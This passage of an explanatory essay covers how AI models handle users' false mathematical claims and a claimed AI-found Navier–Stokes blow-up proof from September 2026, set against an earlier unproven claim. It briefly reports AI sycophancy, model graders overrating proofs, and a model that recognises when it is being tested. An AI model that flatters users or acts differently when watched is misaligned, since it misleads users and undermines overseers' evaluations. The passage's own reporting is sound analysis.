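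Asking a model the same question several times helps modestly. When Petrov and colleagues had a model write four answers and choose the best, its rate of false proofs fell by 5.4 percentage points for a small model and 8.6 for a large one from the same family. Often, one of the four was better than the answer the model chose. Having the model repeatedly check and revise a single answer worked about as well for the large model and better for the small one, where it cut the rate by 12.5 points. Asking models how confident they were hardly helped. Disagreement among repeated answers is therefore a useful warning to a user, though agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are correct.

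Using a second model might reveal what the first one missed. Scientific American describes a system built around a ChatGPT model that can query a "council" including Claude and Gemini when it gets stuck. The system scored six or seven out of ten on a hard set of mathematical problems, the best result in the comparison. But the test measured problem solving, and a model that helps find a proof won't necessarily point out the flaws in a bad one.

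*Beyond Benchmarks* offers more direct evidence. It compares three models' grades for Olympiad proofs with the final grades after human review. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs scored 47 per cent after human review. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score, but Claude gave them 58.9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1 per cent. Gemini and Claude also both graded Gemini's proofs too high. So a second opinion from another company's model can be very accurate or can repeat the first model's mistake, and a user who can't grade the proof will struggle to tell which.

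### The newest models

GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4 on false research statements, which suggests that developers can reduce this kind of sycophancy quickly when they work on it. Anthropic likewise reports that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more replies were too discouraging or dismissive. It also found that Sonnet 5 was much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic saw only modest effects of this on the model's behaviour, but it is a reason for some caution about the improvement.

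The newest models are better at mathematics. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified proofs, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had all scored 100 per cent by 29 October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had scored 99 per cent. Formal proofs also leave much less room for sycophancy, because a proof checker has to accept them.

Someone who asks for an opinion in ordinary English has no such protection. ProofBench doesn't measure how these models respond when a user is wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 95 per cent on Olympiad proofs but 38 per cent on false statements, so a model's skill at proofs may not predict how it handles a user's errors.

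## The AI proof of September 2026 and what it changes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and a Lean version of it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was the second Millennium problem to be solved. AI agents found the proof in less than four days.

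### What OpenAI proved

The proof establishes C and D, the two prize statements that allow an external force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest. A smooth force sets it moving, and it forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti". The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, though its total energy stays finite.

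OpenAI's agents had to find a flow that reaches infinite speed under a smooth force. One can put any flow that blows up into the equations and call whatever is left over the force, but for almost any such flow the leftover blows up too, so it isn't a smooth force. The agents needed a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and friction all become enormous and still cancel almost exactly.

Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai have since written the most readable account of how this works. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, construct the vortex, and Lei and Ren's *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) deals with the leftover. In outline:

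1. Start with a vortex that collapses towards a point. Its width is proportional to a scale λ that shrinks to zero, its length to λ^(1−δ) and its speed to 1/λ^(1+δ), where δ is a positive number smaller than 1/200. The length shrinks slightly more slowly than the width, hence the spaghetti. Multiplying the volume by the square of the speed gives an energy proportional to λ^(1−3δ), so the energy in the core goes to zero even as the speed goes to infinity.
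2. This vortex doesn't satisfy the equations by itself. In a ring-shaped region around the core, it lacks a transfer of momentum that would have to grow without limit as λ shrinks.
3. Fill that region with short bursts of rapid waves. The vortex's layers slide past one another, which first amplifies each burst, and then friction damps it. The waves' velocity averages out to roughly zero, but the momentum they carry does not, and waves of the right strength supply the missing transfer.
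4. The waves introduce smaller errors. Correct these, then correct the errors that the corrections cause, and so on. What remains vanishes faster than any power of λ, so the force stays smooth right through the blow-up.

Statement C requires that no suitable solution exists. One flow that blows up is enough to prove this, because two smooth, finite-energy solutions with the same starting velocity and force must agree for as long as both last, so no other solution can stay smooth past the blowup.

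### Where the ideas came from

Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach of looking for a blow-up with a carefully designed force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as outsiders in a field where most people relied on computer simulations. They built a flow in layers, each finer than the last. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that the existing flow amplifies a small, fine-scale wave until it dominates, just in time for the next layer. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces may not be smooth. By 2023 they had constructed a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but the force was too rough for the Millennium problem.

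Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic overcame this difficulty for the three-dimensional Euler equations and two simpler models. They used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's, and had a Lean-checked proof for Euler by 22 August. They announced it just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI recognises their priority on the Euler result. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) thought their method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

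OpenAI's proof draws a good deal on this work but doesn't simply extend it. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the proof's strategy "closely related" to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their collaborator Fan Zheng. Lei and Ren point out that the earlier constructions keep adding finer layers, while OpenAI's waves make up for momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks. The earlier work probably influenced the proof most in the choice of what to look for.

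OpenAI had started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work the two had done in its products. OpenAI denies having seen that work before its release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of those products helped improve its models.

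### The Clay Institute and the mathematicians

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised the proof as a solution. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, said that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, is slightly more reserved and refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled. The update also defends an unhurried evaluation, on the grounds that the prize depends on broad acceptance as well as correctness.

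Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute therefore can't consider OpenAI's proof before September 2028. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* finds this suspicious, arguing that a company with an unambiguous solution would claim it. But the institute doesn't accept direct submissions, so OpenAI couldn't have collected the prize in September however sure it was.

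Mathematicians who have worked through the proof are more definite. Lei and Ren call it a major advance on the Millennium problem. They claim no original contribution, but their two papers are a serious human check of the argument, running to more than 280 pages and replacing some of OpenAI's steps with simpler ones. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled and that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

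Two weeks after the original write-up came out, Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* that mathematicians were still working through it and found it nearly incomprehensible.

Hansen (2026) raises a more technical objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, arguing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. A faithful translation into Lean requires resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which he proves is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. If he is right about OpenAI's files, the Lean check does not guarantee that the written argument is correct. The Lean proof would still establish C and D, provided that the theorem at the top of the file states them correctly, and a reader can check that statement far more easily than a whole proof. Either way,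 Lei and Ren's reconstruction is better evidence for the written argument than the Lean file is.

### The hope and the timetable

The September 2026 proof makes it hard to treat the hope of solving Navier–Stokes with AI as a sign of delusion. Jones had made the problem sound possibly unsolvable and had doubted that Budden was solving it "in 3 or 4 days". OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours, a little under four days.

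The coincidence is weak evidence about Budden's prospects. He had ChatGPT 5.2, while the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running on a model that OpenAI had been training only since 28 August and that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents generated roughly 130 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

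Buckmaster and Alpöge are a fairer comparison. They also worked as a small team with commercial chatbots, but they had a professional mathematician and, later, much better models. Buckmaster still described progress as slow for most of the year. Their experience suggests that Budden was reasonable to think chatbots could help with the problem, but overconfident in expecting a solution by New Year's Eve. He didn't solve it, and his certainty would have been unjustified even if he had.

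In January, one could already expect rapid progress from AI without believing Budden. In the forum thread that Freeman started about him, Eric Vergo observed that models had gone from writing inept Lean proofs to impressive ones in about a year. He asked how good they would be in another six months, and he thought the Lean community wouldn't be ready.

The case against Budden's files, which contained no working proof, is as strong as it was in January.

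### Whether the result contradicts him

If Budden was claiming A, that a fluid with no external force always stays smooth, OpenAI's proof neither confirms nor refutes his claim. The fluid in the proof starts at rest and is set in motion by an external force. Without that force it would stay at rest forever, which is a smooth solution.

The forced result comes surprisingly close to the unforced problem, though the force is still not zero. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) shrank OpenAI's solution and inserted it into other flows. They showed that near any smooth flow there is another, with the same starting velocity, that blows up. For a fluid that starts at rest, the change in the force can be as small as one likes, but only if the measure of its size gives fairly little weight to fine spatial detail.

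There are other reasons to doubt A. Tao wrote that mathematicians now widely expect blow-up to be possible without forcing. OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to the smoothness and breakdown statements, and reported success only with breakdown. Before that, nearly 100 of its agents had spent about 50 hours finding a blow-up in the Euler equations without forcing. Friction could still prevent blow-up in Navier–Stokes, so this evidence doesn't settle A, but it counts against the claim that Freeman attributed to Budden.

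If Budden was instead claiming a breakdown, OpenAI reached the same conclusion, so he would have been right about the answer but still had no proof of it.

### What an outsider could check

Most people can't judge a proof about fluid equations, but they can find out whether there is anything for others to judge.

| | Budden, by 3 January | OpenAI, 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Lean proof | No, only separate files and a screenshot | Yes, and anyone could run it |
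| Formal statement | A LeanDojo version that two forum users refuted within hours | A Lean version of C and D, which people still had to compare with the official wording |
| Written proof | None | Yes, but very hard to read |
| Experts able to read it | Had no proof to read | Struggled at first; Lei and Ren's first paper appeared later that month |

OpenAI's advantage on the day was therefore mostly in the first and third rows. Readers could at least compare the formal statement with a public version, because Budden's claim had led Tomas Skrivan to submit all four prize statements to Formal Conjectures in January.

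At first, OpenAI's result lacked even this advantage, because the company announced it on a call with reporters before releasing the proof. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted this with Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had already published Lean files. Until OpenAI released its own files, outsiders had only the company's word, much as they had only Budden's in December. OpenAI had a much better record in mathematics than Budden, which was a reason to take its announcement seriously, but people still needed to see the proof.

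Buckmaster and Alpöge's work also shows how little one can tell about an AI-written proof from its appearance. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised that one of the papers they released was "AI slop". But Lean had accepted the Euler proof, whereas Budden's first file looked more or less like mathematics and didn't compile. The pair were also careful to describe their claimed blow-up for an easier version of Navier–Stokes as unverified.

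Jason Rute had predicted in January that Lean users would quickly reduce any claimed Millennium proof to "either interesting non-trivial mathematics or to trivial broken Lean". They did this with Budden's files in a few days, using checks that would have given the same result whatever his mental health.

### Later reassessments

No one, including Budden and Jones, appears to have published anything since September that revisits the episode. Much of the original argument took place on Twitter, so there may be posts that never reached a wider audience. The Plus Maths podcast *Chris Budd: Did AI prove the Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem?* is an interview with a mathematics professor, not with Budden.

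Budden could still clear up a lot by saying which of the four statements he thought he had proved and publishing whatever argument he had. If it was statement A, OpenAI hasn't already proved it, and a valid proof would be even more remarkable now that so many experts expect the opposite. Jones would have to drop his suggestion that the problem may be unsolvable, but his complaint about Budden's prompts doesn't depend on that suggestion.
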